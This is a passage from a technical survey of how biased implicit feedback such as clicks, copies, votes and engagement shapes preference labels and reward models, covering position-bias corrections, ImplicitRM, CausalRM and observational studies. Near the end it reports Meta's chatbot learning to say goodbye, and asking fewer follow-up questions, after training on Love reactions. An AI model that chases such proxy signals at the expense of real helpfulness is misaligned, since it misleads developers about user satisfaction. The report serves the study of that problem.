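Researchers tested most of these corrections on simulated clicks until the Chinese search company Baidu released logs of 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. Experts had rated results for about 7,000 searches from 0 to 4, so researchers could check click-trained rankings against human judgement. The team that prepared the dataset found that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks. But a random ordering beat every model in the comparison, so something else had probably gone wrong.

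Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, repeated the work on cleaned samples of the logs. They estimated the visibility of each position by four methods, all of which showed a strong advantage for the top of the page. The corrections clearly improved click predictions but hardly changed agreement with the experts. Among small models that used ready-made text features, a few corrections brought slight gains and others none. Inverse propensity weighting sometimes made the ranking significantly worse.

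The team also trained six language models from scratch on the clicks. In the table, the ranking score measures how well a model places highly rated results near the top. A random order scores about 6.7. The click error is the same logarithmic penalty that reward models use.

| What the model learned from | Correction | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
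| Each result separately | None | 7.25 | 0.227 |
| Each result separately | Visibility learned alongside relevance | 7.46 | 0.218 |
| Each result separately | Inverse propensity weighting | 6.30 | 0.222 |
| Results compared within a list | None | 8.48 | – |
| Results compared within a list | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.45 | – |
| Results compared within a list | Propensities and relevance learned in turn | 7.80 | – |

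Inverse propensity weighting made the first kind of model better at predicting clicks but worse than chance at ranking, so a test on held-out clicks alone would have shown an improvement. The best model had no correction, but it compared results within the same list, much as within-thread pairs compare replies to the same post. Each figure in the table comes from one model trained with default settings, so small differences may be due to chance. The tests with ready-made features averaged five runs, and the choice between separate and within-list training again mattered much more than the correction.

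Even BM25, an old formula based on matching words, agreed with the experts better than any model the team trained on clicks.

It is unclear why the corrections failed. The models trained on the top ten results for each search, while the experts also rated documents from much further down, and only 12.7% of the rated searches appeared in the training data. The propensities may also have been wrong. Hager and colleagues estimated them from documents that had appeared in several positions, but Baidu probably hadn't moved those documents at random. If it ranked a document higher for users who were more likely to want it, the lower positions would look less visible than they were, and the weights on clicks there would be too large. All four estimation methods could share this error, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the propensities are right.

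Users and experts may also have wanted different things. Hager and colleagues note that people search to meet a need of the moment, which an annotator can't see. If so, a correction could move a model closer to users' preferences but not to the experts' ratings, and this would count as a failure in the Baidu test. The test had no separate record of what users preferred, so it can't show whether a correction was bad or the experts' ratings were an unsuitable standard.

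### Combining weights with predictions

Doubly robust estimation adds a second safeguard, a model that predicts what people would have done if they had seen the item. For each person, let m be the predicted approval, o be 1 if the person saw the item, and y be their actual verdict. The estimate is the average of

$$m + \frac{o}{e}(y - m)$$

which starts with the prediction and corrects it using the people whose verdicts are known. If the propensities are right, the correction removes the prediction's errors on average. If the predictions are right, there is nothing to correct, and the propensities no longer matter.

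Suppose 100 people visit a page, 20 of them see an answer, and 6 of those approve of it. The true approval rate is 30%, but a model predicts 25%, which means 25 approvals if all 100 visitors saw the answer and 5 among the 20 who did. The doubly robust estimate starts with the model's 25 and adds the gap between actual and predicted approvals, divided by the propensity (the chance of seeing the answer). With the correct propensity of 20%, the estimate is 25 + (6 − 5)/0.2 = 30 approving visitors. With a mistaken propensity of 40%, it falls to 27.5, while weighting alone gives 6/0.4 = 15.

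*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* applies this idea to training on preference labels. With enough data, its method gives the right answer if either the model of people's preferences or the reference policy is correct. The reference policy, which models how likely each reply was to appear, serves as the propensity.

This protection depends on knowing who saw the item without voting for it. In click logs, a person who looked and disapproved leaves the same record as a person who never looked. If a developer used the expected number of viewers in place of the unknown actual number, the protection would vanish. With the mistaken propensity of 40%, the developer would assume 40 viewers and 10 predicted approvals, and the estimate would be 25 + (6 − 10)/0.4 = 15, the same as weighting alone gives.

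### Satisfied users who do nothing

A chatbot user has normally seen the reply, so the uncertain step is whether a satisfied user does anything about it. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, built a method called ImplicitRM for this problem. A copied reply, in their model, requires both satisfaction (Y\* = 1) and an inclination to act (T = 1):

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

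This divides users into four groups, three of which look identical in the logs.

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copies the reply | Does nothing |
| Not satisfied | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Treating every uncopied reply as a failure would penalise the kinds of reply that people rarely copy even when they like them. A user may paste a good answer to a factual question into a document, but has little reason to copy an enjoyable conversation.

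ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate s, the chance that the user is satisfied, and another to estimate t, the chance that the user is inclined to act. If a user doesn't copy a reply, the chance that they were satisfied anyway is

$$\frac{s(1-t)}{1 - st}$$

With s at 60% and t at 20%, this is 0.48/0.88, or about 55%. The software then trains the satisfaction model as if 55% of users who didn't copy such a reply had liked it. It updates the model of acting similarly, recalculates the percentages, and repeats.

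Wang and colleagues compared this method with a naive model that treats uncopied replies as disliked, and with fourteen other methods. They scored each model by R-squared, the share of variation in the true labels that its predictions account for.

| Dataset | Naive | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
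| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM does much better than the naive model, but the best existing methods already achieve most of that gain. Those methods come from research on learning from positive and unlabelled examples, and they don't assume that a user who didn't copy a response disliked it. Standard weighting and doubly robust estimation do assume this here, and both did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. ImplicitRM also beat the naive model when each of five general-purpose language models replaced the usual base reward model. With the largest, Qwen3-32B, R-squared on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.61 to 0.81.

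The team simulated the copying in these tests. They started from datasets of ratings, which came from GPT-4 in the case of UltraFeedback, and converted each rating to "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The simulated chance of copying depended only on whether the user was satisfied. A satisfied user was therefore equally likely to copy a piece of code or a joke, although the method was invented because real users are more likely to copy some kinds of content than others.

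The simulation also makes R-squared hard to interpret. If every satisfied user has the same chance of copying, copy rates rank the replies correctly but understate the share of users who were satisfied. Suppose half of all replies satisfy everyone, the other half satisfy no one, and satisfied users copy half the time. A naive model that learned the copy rates perfectly would predict 0.5 for the good replies and 0 for the bad ones. It would rank every good reply above every bad one, but its R-squared would be only 0.5. If satisfied users copied a fifth of the time, its R-squared would be negative. Some of ImplicitRM's gain therefore probably comes from correcting the level of the predictions, which matters less for a reward model than their order.

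It may not be the whole gain, because the team also used the reward models to train language models for safety. One of them, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, gave safe replies to 93% of the adversarial prompts in the HarmBench test after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% after training with the naive model. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, classified the replies as safe or unsafe.

### Why a copy rate can't reveal satisfaction

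Suppose users copy 12% of replies of a certain kind. They could be satisfied with 60% of the replies and copy 20% of those, or be satisfied with 30% and copy 40% of those.

| | 60% satisfied, 20% act | 30% satisfied, 40% act |
|---|---|---|
| Users who copy | 12% | 12% |
| Share of the others who were satisfied | 55% | 20% |
| Satisfied users in total | 12% + 0.55 × 88% = 60% | 12% + 0.20 × 88% = 30% |

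The last row shows why repeating ImplicitRM's calculation can't determine the right figure. If the software starts with 60%, the updated figure is 60%, and if it starts with 30%, the updated figure is 30%. The formulas are also symmetrical, so swapping the model of satisfaction and the model of acting wouldn't change how well they fit the data.

Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of belonging to the four groups are correct. But anyone who knew those probabilities would already know how many silent users were satisfied, which is what the method is meant to find out. The proof doesn't show that data on copying can supply correct probabilities.

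The condition proved by Chen and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Search logs can separate visibility from appeal because the same document appears in different positions. In ImplicitRM, both satisfaction and the chance of acting may depend on everything about the prompt and reply, so each reply is a separate case with nothing connecting it to the others. The models can still give sensible results if the network happens to favour smooth or simple patterns, but a developer could not check this from the logs.

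It can help to make a stronger assumption, that the chance of a satisfied user copying a reply is the same for two replies to the same prompt. That chance then cancels in the ratio of their copy rates, just as a thread's traffic cancels in within-thread pairs. A reply copied by 12% of its readers would then satisfy twice as large a share of readers as one copied by 6%. The assumption is reasonable for two versions of a short email, but less so when one reply contains a block of code and the other explains the idea in prose.

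### Noisy feedback and strong feelings

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) deals with clicks, copies and upvotes that may be both mistaken and unrepresentative. It changes the training penalty to allow for errors in the feedback, and weights each piece of feedback by the inverse of the chance that a user would give it.

A common way to correct for errors is to work backwards from their rates. Suppose 10% of satisfied users press thumbs-down by accident and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-up. If s is the true share of satisfied users, the observed share of thumbs-up is 0.9s + 0.05(1 − s), so an observed share of 73% means that s is 80%. This works only if the developer knows the error rates. The developer can't estimate them from thumbs alone, because the same 73% would also be observed if s were 73% and nobody made mistakes.

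The second part addresses people's tendency to give feedback when they feel strongly. Suppose 1,000 people read a reply. It mildly pleases 800, and 2% of them press thumbs-up. It infuriates the other 200, and 20% of them press thumbs-down. The developer receives 16 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, so only 29% of the feedback is positive. Dividing each count by the true chance that those readers give feedback yields 16/0.02 = 800 and 40/0.2 = 200, which recovers the correct 80% positive.

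But Wang and colleagues define the propensity as the probability of feedback for a given response. For this reply it is 56 in 1,000, or 5.6%, for every reader. Dividing both totals by 0.056 leaves the positive share at 29%. Weights based on the text can correct for some replies attracting more feedback than others, but not for angry readers being more likely than contented ones to give feedback on the same reply. That difference makes the propensity depend on a feeling that the developer sees only when the user reports it, which breaks the condition set by Joachims and colleagues that the propensity depend only on what the site records.

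CausalRM's reported gains are 49.2% on the safety test WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. The reward-modelling benchmarks are again HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain annotations rather than logged reactions. As with ImplicitRM, success on them is evidence that the method can correct the kinds of bias its designers anticipated, but much weaker evidence about how satisfied people are if they never press a button.

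### Measuring the chance of acting

A chatbot developer could find out how many silent users are satisfied by picking 1% of replies at random and asking the user whether the reply helped. Unlike a copy button, the question lets dissatisfied users respond too. If 60% say yes and 12% copy, and every copier was satisfied, then satisfied users copy 20% of the time, which rules out the explanation in which 30% are satisfied. Repeating this for code, factual answers and conversation would show how satisfied users' chance of copying differs between them.

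Many people will ignore a request for feedback, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. If 30% of those asked reply and 60% of the replies are positive, then 18% of everyone asked is known to be satisfied and 12% is known not to be. The other 70% are unknown, so the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. Asking again or offering a small reward would narrow the range.

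Encouraging users to copy is less informative than asking them a question. Suppose the developer gives a random half of users a more prominent copy button and their copy rate rises from 12% to 24%. It could be that 60% of users are satisfied and the button raised their chance of copying from 20% to 40%, or that 30% are satisfied and it raised their chance from 40% to 80%. The experiment shows that at least 24% are satisfied, provided the button doesn't lead people to copy replies they dislike, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

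Because the developer sets the chance that a reply is picked for a question, random questions also give doubly robust estimation a known propensity, which ordinary logs lack. Suppose a model trained on copies predicts that 45,000 of 100,000 replies satisfied their readers. Among the 1,000 replies picked for a question, it predicts that 450 did, but 600 readers say they were satisfied. If everyone asked has answered, each answer represents 100 readers, so the corrected total is 45,000 + 150 × 100 = 60,000, however poor the original model was. A thousand answers are enough to correct the total, and perhaps the totals for a few broad types of reply, but far too few to correct the prediction for each reply. A developer who wants a label for one particular pair therefore still has to assume that similar replies have similar chances of being copied.

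## Checking inferred preferences against independent judgements

A developer can ask a random sample of chatbot users whether a reply helped, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on who copies which replies. Researchers can get similar evidence for forums by showing people two posts side by side, without scores, and asking which they like better. If votes are a good guide to preference, people should usually pick the post that scored higher.

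### A guessing game with Reddit's pictures

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) ran this test as an online game. Each round showed the player two image posts from the same subreddit, with their titles, and asked which one the player preferred and which had received more upvotes on Reddit. The researchers wanted the preference answers and added the guessing question to make people want to play. The game revealed both scores after each round and ended after ten pairs. It chose the pairs, so players couldn't seek out images they felt strongly about, and it randomized which image appeared on the left.

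By 7 March 2017 the team had 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs of images, about 50 per pair. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with the 50% expected by chance. View counts from Imgur, which hosted many of the images, predicted the majority's preference about as well, at 64.7%.

A single player's preference matched the Reddit score only 54% of the time. The two figures fit together if most pairs were close. Suppose the winning image got an average share m of the judgements, whether or not Reddit had scored it higher. Then

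$$0.68m + 0.32(1 - m) = 0.54$$

and m is about 0.61. Even a label that always named the majority's favourite would match a randomly chosen player only about 61% of the time. By this measure, Reddit's scores got about a third of the way from coin-tossing to the best that any label could do.

The players are also an imperfect standard when a pair is close. If 55% of all people prefer one image, a panel of 50 will still favour the other about a quarter of the time. Some of the 32% of pairs in which Reddit's scores disagreed with the players are therefore probably mistakes by the panel. Panel error can't explain all of them, because Reddit's accuracy was about 60% on the pairs that divided players most and still only about 75% on those with high agreement.

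These results are less favourable to Reddit's scores than those of the earlier fixed-effects study by Stoddard, who also worked on the game. Glenski and colleagues point out that, without an outside standard, nobody can say how well such a model must fit for its estimates to count as preferences.

### How much a wide gap helps

The team had ranked the images by their score relative to others in the same subreddit. When one image was in the top 5% and the other in the bottom half, the majority preferred the higher-scoring image nearly 90% of the time. When both were in the top 5%, the score predicted the majority's preference significantly less well. The team concludes that differences in score within the top quarter mean little. It also warns that the figure of nearly 90% is based on few pairs, since most of the 400 pairs were less than 20 percentile points apart.

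This gives some support to the Stanford maintainers' advice to train only on pairs in which the winner has more than twice the loser's score. But two posts can pass that test and still be close in rank. Posts with 4,000 and 1,900 points, for example, may both be in the top 5% of their subreddit, where the game's players often disagreed with Reddit. A filter that fits the evidence better would rank each reply within its own community and require a gap of about 60 percentile points, because scores predicted the players' choices well when the gap was larger than that.

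Such a filter would discard most of the data. The remaining pairs would mainly contrast a very popular reply with a neglected one. These pairs are probably more useful for teaching a reward model to avoid bad replies than for teaching it to choose between two good ones.

The test used images and raw scores, so it doesn't directly evaluate the timestamp rule or any other method of pairing texts. Its paired images were separate posts that could have drawn very different audiences. Two replies in one thread share the thread's traffic, so labels from such pairs might do better than 68%. Labels from forum datasets might also do worse, because many of their pairs contain two low scores. Every pair in the game had at least one image from the top quarter, and the team left out pairs of low-scoring images because early testers found them too hard. LitBench used crowd workers' comparisons of stories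 to check a trained model's choices, not the vote labels themselves.

A developer could run the missing test cheaply by showing each of 2,000 pairs from the Stanford dataset to one reader from the relevant subreddit, with the scores and times hidden. The share of readers who agree with the label would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. One reader per pair is enough because the aim is to measure the labels' average accuracy. Repeating the test on pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher would show whether the timestamp rule selects better labels.

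Reddit's scores matched the game players' judgements more often in small subreddits than in large ones, the largest being r/pics with 18.4 million subscribers. In a large subreddit, posts that don't get votes early are quickly buried under newer ones, so position bias may distort scores more there. But the comparison covered only eight subreddits, so some other difference between small and large ones could explain the pattern.

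### Observational estimates beside experiments

Another way to check a correction is to test the statistical method behind it. Researchers take an effect already measured in a randomised experiment, set aside the experiment's control group, and try to recover the effect from the remaining data. The experiment serves as the benchmark because random assignment removes confounding on average, even from unrecorded variables, though *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) stresses that experiments also need assumptions.

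Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, studied 15 Facebook advertising campaigns, each run as an experiment in which Facebook kept a random group of users from seeing the campaign. The researchers then ignored that group and compared users who saw the advertisement with users who were eligible but didn't see it. These groups differ because Facebook targets advertisements at people likely to respond, and because frequent visitors see more of them.

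For three of the campaigns, the table gives the estimated "lift", the percentage by which the advertisement raised purchases among people who saw it. The last column gives the range of estimates from five matching, weighting and regression methods that used all the available information about users.

| Campaign | Experiment | Simple comparison | Matched on age and gender | All information, five methods |
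|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4 | 73% | 316% | 222% | 37% to 100% |
| Study 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 3,414% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| Study 15 | 2.4% | 126% | 26% | −14% to −12% |

The corrections were fairly accurate in Study 4, left a very large overestimate in Study 9, and went too far in Study 15. Most errors across the campaigns were overestimates. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. No method was reliably better than the others. Facebook's own "match" variable, a composite of many user characteristics and behaviours, helped most, while census data and measures of activity on the site helped less.

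Without the experiment, a researcher would have had little warning that some estimates were far off. Even in those campaigns, after matching, users who saw an advertisement closely resembled those who didn't on the recorded variables.

More data didn't solve the problem. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and over 5,000 facts about each user. They used double machine learning, the method that Frauen and colleagues recommend. The median lift in the experiments was 29% for early steps such as viewing a page, 18% for intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and 5% for purchases and other final steps. Double machine learning gave medians of 83%, 58% and 24%. Its estimates were usually closer to the experimental results than those from a simple comparison, but still too inaccurate to rely on.

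Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the model. Facebook decides who sees an advertisement through an auction held each time a space becomes available, and it doesn't keep most of the details for later analysis. The errors were smaller when a campaign sought new customers rather than people who had already dealt with the company, and when few people would have bought the product without the advertisement.

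The same difficulty would arise with votes on a personalised feed. If a feed shows a post mainly to people likely to enjoy it, a high approval rate partly reflects good targeting. Stack Exchange shows posts to nearly everyone in the same order, so the problem should be milder there.

### When past behaviour was enough

A study of link sharing on Facebook had much better results. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) studied how much seeing a friend share a link makes someone share it too. Facebook had hidden the friend's post from the news feed for a small random set of user-link pairs. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they could see the post and 0.019% when Facebook hid it, so seeing it made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

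Without the experiment, a researcher would compare two groups, people whose friends had shared the link and people whose friends hadn't. But friends have similar interests and read similar websites, so many people in the first group would have shared the link anyway.

| Adjustment | How many times as likely to share | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | – | 231% |
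| Age and gender, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All variables, including past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 | Under 10% |
| Randomised experiment | 6.8 | – |

One variable, how often the person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, accounted for most of the reduction in bias. The full model removed 97% of the original bias, and its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. The improvement came mostly from popular websites. For the fifth of websites that had been least popular before the study, hardly anyone had a record of sharing links from them, and every correction left about as much bias as no correction.

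The forum equivalent of that variable would be how often each voter had upvoted the same author or topic before. Reddit and Stack Exchange could calculate this from their own records, but outsiders can't. Even the platforms would have few past votes to use for new topics and unfamiliar kinds of writing.

### When people choose for themselves

Adjusting for user characteristics worked worst where users had chosen their own treatment. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) studied four Twitter features that users could turn off: personalised phone notifications, personalised emails, the personalised timeline, and a filter that removed low-quality notifications. In each experiment, a random control group never had the feature, and 1% to 10% of the other users turned it off. The observational analysis compared those who turned it off with those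 who kept it.

The experiments found that the three personalisation features increased the time people spent on Twitter, but every observational method estimated that they reduced it. For the quality filter, the observational methods got the direction right but exaggerated its effect on how often users blocked strangers by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

The team had adjusted for up to twelve variables, including the account's age, number of followers and privacy settings, and weighting made the groups similar on almost all of them. But people who change their settings may be unusually keen users, or they may be people who will enjoy Twitter more without the feature. In the second case, their preference is itself the confounder. Milli and colleagues argue that adjusting for it would require a good model of that preference, but a researcher who had one would have little need for the votes.

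Forum readers make similar choices when they sort by "new" instead of "best" or scroll to the end of a thread. If a developer adjusted for a few characteristics and treated those choices as otherwise random, the correction could push the label in the wrong direction. A modest error in the size of an effect often leaves the order of two answers unchanged, but if the sign is wrong, the developer adds votes where they should subtract them.

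These studies measured purchases, shared links, time on a site and blocked accounts, so their percentages don't transfer to votes. They also tested only methods that adjust for recorded differences. Milli and colleagues note that instrumental variables and regression discontinuities deal with confounders through their design. That is a good reason to prefer these methods where their own assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether they hold.

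### Votes from people who didn't look

Correcting for visibility assumes that people have read what they vote on. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) used a browser extension to record the clicks of 309 consenting Reddit users for a year. These users voted on 41,540 posts, and for 30,421 of them (73%) they voted without first opening either the content or the comments. Only about 17% of participants opened one or the other before at least 80% of their votes.

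Their votes still reflect a preference, but often one about the headline. A reward model trained on the full articles would then wrongly attribute the headline's appeal to the articles' text. Correcting for position wouldn't help, because the voters had seen the headline and responded to it.

The finding applies to posts, while most preference datasets use comments and answers, which the page displays without another click. Participants cast about four and a half times as many votes on comments as on posts. The extension couldn't detect how much of a comment they read, so a long answer may win votes from people who read only its first few lines.

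About half of the participants voted in less than 1% of their recorded interactions, so a score gives great weight to the minority who vote often. The participants had volunteered for the study, so they may not be typical Reddit users.

### Engagement and what people say they want

Clicks and reading time are harder to interpret as preferences, because people may give their attention to things they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown, and they also collected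 the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Participants rated the tweets chosen for engagement only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site. A developer who took time spent as a sign of preference would therefore have concluded that people preferred the ranking, which was barely true overall and false for political tweets.

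Votes may match people's answers better than this, because upvoting is more deliberate than lingering. The study tested a blend of signals, so it can't show how well likes alone would have done. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating about twenty tweets in a row is tiring.

People's stated preferences aren't a neutral standard either. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by participants' stated preferences, the tweets shown were less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Survey labels would pass these tastes on to a reward model just as votes would.

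In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) study 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. They compare the values expressed in posts with the values people say they hold, and describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for those values.

### The judges disagree too

A defender of vote labels can reply that it is unfair to expect votes to predict a consensus when the independent judges disagree among themselves. Paid annotators often disagree, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' study, and the GuessTheKarma players were divided too. Only 10% of pairs had an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) above 0.40, which corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18, assuming players would agree half the time by chance.

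That reply accounts for only part of the error. When annotators see both texts in random order, much of their disagreement is noise that would average out with more judgements, but the errors that visibility causes would not.

A stronger defence of the score is that the judges differed from the voters. Many of the game's players came from a subreddit about web games, and they were judging photographs and jokes that had appeared months or years earlier. If photographers on r/photocritique reward careful composition while passing gamers prefer a sunset, the mismatch reflects a difference in taste and isn't evidence against the score. Glenski and colleagues found that active members of a subreddit were no better than outsiders at guessing which image had scored higher (about 63% for both). This is weak evidence that membership mattered little, because they had deliberately chosen subreddits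 where specialist knowledge wasn't important. Such knowledge would matter a great deal for legal or engineering questions, where a panel of strangers might prefer a confident wrong answer that the forum had voted down. Baidu's expert raters may also judge results differently from its users.

The next table lists each design's main assumption and how well its results have agreed with evidence from outside the data it corrects. A check on the size of position bias is easier to pass than a check on the labels, because labels also depend on herding and on who votes.

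| Design | Key assumption | Check against an outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised order or hidden scores | Participants resemble the readers whose preferences the developer wants | Serves as the standard for other designs |
| Raw vote totals | Both texts had equal exposure and equal herding | Yes, for images: agreed with the majority in 68% of pairs (Glenski and colleagues) |
| Wide gap in scores | The gap is too large for visibility or luck to explain | Yes, for images: nearly 90% for the widest gaps, but from few pairs |
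| Timestamp rule | The later reply had no more viewers than the earlier one | Indirect: crowd workers chose the favourites of a model trained on LitBench 57% of the time |
| Fixed effects | Luck in one period doesn't affect later rank | Yes, for songs: recovered their relative success in MusicLab's independent group |
| Same content or author, posted twice | Timing and audience don't differ between postings | Partial: retweet counts for identical tweets had a correlation of 0.85 under strict limits |
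| Instruments | The instrument affects later votes only through exposure or early votes | Partial: an estimate for Amazon's recommendations resembled an experiment on another shopping site |
| Page cutoffs and changes of sorting rule | Items near the cutoff are alike, or groups would have changed in parallel | The advertising study measured position effects, not preference labels |
| Harvesting from two rankings | Chance decides which ranking a visitor sees | Yes, for position bias: came close to deliberate swaps in two search engines |
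| Propensity weights | The estimated chance of being seen is right | Yes, for search: little or no gain against Baidu's experts, and sometimes a loss |
| Adjusting for user characteristics | No unrecorded trait affects both exposure and response | Yes, for other behaviour: large errors for advertising (Gordon and colleagues) and Twitter settings (Milli and colleagues), small ones for link sharing (Eckles and Bakshy) |

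## What language models learn from uncorrected and corrected labels

A biased label does harm only if the model trained on it learns the bias. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, tested whether this happens by using a phrase that no voter had seen. On Academia Stack Exchange, a site for questions about university life, answers posted on Mondays score higher on average than those posted on Fridays. Question scores follow the same weekly pattern and rise and fall with views, so the cause is probably traffic rather than better writing on Mondays.

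Loghmani took 33,194 short answers and added "Happy Monday!" to the start of the 4,937 that had been posted on a Monday. Loghmani then trained SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, in two stages. In the first, plain fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the answers. The second used 11,886 pairs of answers to the same question, with the higher-scoring answer labelled as preferred, much as in Askell and colleagues' vote-based pretraining. This stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The table gives the share of replies to 3,000 new questions that contained each word.

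| Stage | "Happy" | "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After plain fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After preference training | 21.2% | 11.8% |

Plain fine-tuning reproduced the greeting in roughly one reply in seven, about as often as it occurs in the data. Preference training then raised the share of replies with "Happy" by more than half.

The bias in the labels was tiny. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 52%. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so a developer who inspected the labels would probably not have noticed the bias.

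It seems somewhat unlikely that so small an imbalance caused the whole increase. Preference training may exaggerate any common opening, regardless of which answers contained it. Adding the greeting to Friday answers instead, or to a random seventh of all answers, would have tested this, but Loghmani reports no such control. At least 44% of the replies with "Happy" after preference training also lacked "Monday", so the model often produced something other than the full greeting. The percentages average 25 runs from only five trained models, so the true margins of error are wider than the reported ones. The rise in "Happy" is large enough to exceed these wider margins, but the rise in "Monday" may not be.

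Training on real user feedback had a similar effect on Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a Love reaction, because users tend to give hearts when they end a conversation. The end of a conversation is therefore a confounder, since it makes both goodbyes and hearts more likely. Training on Love reactions raised the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reactions had a moderate weight and to 2.8% when they had a heavy one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the heavily weighted version sometimes said goodbye on every turn. That version also received more hearts overall, but it had become more cheerful too, so the goodbyes may not explain the increase. Meta would have to add goodbyes to replies at random to find out whether they attract hearts.

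### Headlines from experiments and from logs

A model may still learn something useful from uncorrected logs. Loghmani measured how much using data from Upworthy, a news site that tested headlines by showing alternatives to randomly chosen visitors and recording the click-through rate, the share of viewers who clicked. Loghmani trained one model on 24,842 pairs of headlines, where both headlines in a pair came from the same test and had a statistically significant difference in click-through rate. To imitate the records of a site that never runs experiments, Loghmani then kept one random headline from each test and trained a second model to predict the click-through rate of a single headline.

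On new pairs from the experiments, the first model reached an AUC of 0.82 and the second 0.74. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The second model, trained on the single-headline logs, therefore achieved three quarters of the first model's improvement over guessing.

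The gap between 0.74 and 0.82 doesn't isolate the effect of confounding, because the models also differed in training data and task. The second model was trained on 7,285 headlines, about 26% of the 27,745 used for the first. The first model learned only from clear wins, while the second had to predict exact rates, noise included. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model trained on individual click-through rates was worse at ordering similar texts than one trained on pairs. A fairer comparison would have limited the first Upworthy model to pairs drawn from about 7,285 headlines.

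Loghmani's logs were also cleaner than real ones because chance determined which headline stayed in the data. Editors at a site without experiments would publish the headline they liked best and might give promising stories a better place on the page. Results from real logs could therefore be worse than 0.74, even though the comparison makes Loghmani's logs look worse than they are.

Upworthy's click-through rates varied from month to month, and the monthly averages in separate parts of the data had correlations of 96% to 97%. A model that recognises which month a story comes from can therefore predict clicks better without knowing anything about headlines. Regularisation discourages this by penalising large weights. Training minimises

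$$\text{mean squared error} + \lambda \sum_k w_k^2$$

where the w_k are the model's weights and a larger λ forces them closer to zero. On held-out logs, the best λ for the largest model was 18,000. On the randomised headline pairs it was 50,000, and by that point the model's predictions followed the monthly pattern less closely. Larger models generally needed stronger regularisation, and when Loghmani kept λ fixed, increasing the model's size eventually made the results worse.

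A site with only logs can't discover that 50,000 is the better value, because its held-out data contain the same monthly pattern as its training data. It could regularise more than is optimal on the held-out data, but it would have to guess how much more. Confounding may explain only part of the difference. Predicting a headline's click-through rate also requires knowing how popular its topic is, which doesn't help to choose between two headlines for the same story.

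### Subtracting the confounder's effect

When the developer knows what the confounder is, another option is to remove its effect from the reward before training. Loghmani's example is a model that writes titles for Airbnb listings. Titles with the word "affordable" may get more bookings because the properties are cheap, so a model trained on bookings might call a luxury riverside house affordable. Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, assumes that

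$$y = g(T, F) + h(C) + \text{noise}$$

where y is the outcome, T is the text, F is the other relevant features and C is the confounder, here the price. The developer estimates h, subtracts it from y, and trains the reward model on what remains. Loghmani estimated h with an instrument, though other methods would fit the same framework.

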